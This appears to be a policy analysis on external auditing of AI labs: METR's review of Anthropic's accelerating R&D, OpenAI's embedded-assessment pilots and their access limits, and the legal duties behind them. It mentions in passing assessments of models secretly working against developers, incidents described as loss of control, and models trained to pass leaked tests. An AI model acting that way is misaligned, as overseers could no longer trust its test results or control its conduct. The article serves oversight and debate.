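METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Readers can see these estimates, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, so they have to rely more on METR's judgement about how long it could last.

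Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defence that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is stronger than ordinary trade secrecy, because a faster race could increase the danger that METR was studying. But withholding information that would help competitors also benefits Anthropic commercially, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason weighed. The redactions did not hide the main result, which was unwelcome.

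A government body or an independent board could read the full version without either drawback. METR has played a similar role. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

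### The first contracts at OpenAI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Access to agreed models, claims and periods only |
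| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, with tools that analyse what happens inside a model | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would be one of an auditor's more basic jobs.

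Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff would spend six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and could read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

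The ban on publishing results about internal-only models mainly affects when the public learns of them. If Transluce found a fault in an unreleased model, OpenAI could learn of it in time to hold the release, but the public couldn't read about it before then. Telling OpenAI would be enough if the finding moved OpenAI's estimate across its own release threshold. If OpenAI would still release the model but society would rather hold it, public pressure could come only after the launch.

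Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise disputes with the committee directly. This lets people who don't manage the product see unredacted evidence, though the published terms don't oblige the committee to act on it. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would also cover how test results inform release decisions.

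Apollo Research planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders can't check why OpenAI withholds information, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Without that explanation, a favourable result could falsely reassure readers, who wouldn't know how much the audit had left out.

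Apollo used that right in early December. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing.

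Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to judge who is right. Both accounts may be true, since one very large training run can contain a great deal of evidence but little that applies to other models. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expected that Apollo would have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo's final report had no publication date at that point.

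OpenAI generally defends the pilots by saying that embedded assessment has no established standards yet. It told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. This is a fair reason to start small (METR's own first embedded assessment lasted only three weeks), but a weaker reason to say that the pilots fulfil the September promise.

### Employees as sources

Staff can tell an assessor which records to ask for. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of Nightingale, who says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

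Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee can't use the pilot to raise a concern in confidence. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others. Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

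The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. It also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to surprise it.

Fear of losing their jobs could silence employees even where the rules let them speak. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. The three argue that the pilots' terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and they see those terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after such a promise.

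These accounts mostly address different things. A company can have good grounds to dismiss someone for mishandling confidential information and still give its assessors too little access. But colleagues who can't tell what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to say little to any assessor. Clear written rules on what staff may share would make this less likely. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluation also asks for protection from retaliation.

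### Protecting the assessor's secrets

Assessors have secrets to protect too, although most discussion of confidentiality has concerned the developer's. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should protect their criteria against gaming. A developer that knows the exact questions in a test can train a model to answer them well without making it safer.

Suppose this leak halves the share of dangerous models that test A detects, from 80% to 40%, and leaves its false alarms unchanged. The probability that a model with a clear result is dangerous then rises from 2.4% to 6.9%. If the assessor doesn't know that its test has leaked, it will still report 2.4%. The developer may not know either, because test questions can get into training data by accident.

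Embedded work makes these secrets harder to keep. Apollo's team works on OpenAI's equipment, and Transluce will use some of its own tests on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. This helps protect OpenAI's models from theft, but it may also let OpenAI see how the tests work. A contract could bar the developer from training on the assessor's material, as contracts already bar assessors from disclosing the developer's information.

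If an assessor kept everything about its tests secret, readers would not know the method well enough to judge the results, and the developer would lack the detail it needs to correct mistakes and repair faults. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks assessors to be open about their methods as well as their findings. An assessor can do this and still protect its tests by announcing the kind of test and its error rates in advance, keeping the individual questions secret until the assessment is over, and writing new ones for the next round.

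Developers have a similar claim to a delay in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix findings before they are published. A delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit. The contract should also settle whether the developer may launch the model during the delay, because otherwise the public could be using it before learning of the fault.

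### Which duties bind

Most of these arrangements exist because companies agreed to them. The main public commitments differ in whom they bind and how much they require.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | No | Signatories pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies choose whether to sign | Signatories ensure that qualified, independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations |
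| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large frontier developers | A published safety framework that covers the use of third parties, and an independent audit every year |

President Trump has called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it doesn't explain how companies should conduct the reviews. A company could therefore claim to honour it with almost any outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its pilots support its commitments under the accord.

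The EU code goes further by calling for qualified, independent evaluators. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with their binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

Illinois has the firmest requirement of the three. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether it meets the relevant section of the law, whose requirements include publishing a framework. The audit doesn't cover whether a particular release would do more good than harm. A yearly audit may come too late for many decisions, since OpenAI released two flagship models between September and November 2026 and shelved another. The duty to hire an auditor also doesn't in itself stop a launch after a bad result.

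Charnock and colleagues propose several ways to ensure that assessors' findings get a response. The developer would name a senior employee who must review the findings, and would publish which recommendations it will adopt and how it plans to do so. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to a government agency as a last resort. Only the agency could take the decision away from the developer, and only if it had the power to stop a release.

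Courts can also act, though usually after the harm is done. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Suits like this make carelessness more expensive, but they may also make a developer wary of letting assessors create a detailed record of its failures. A legal duty to admit assessors would make it harder for the developer to turn them away for that reason.
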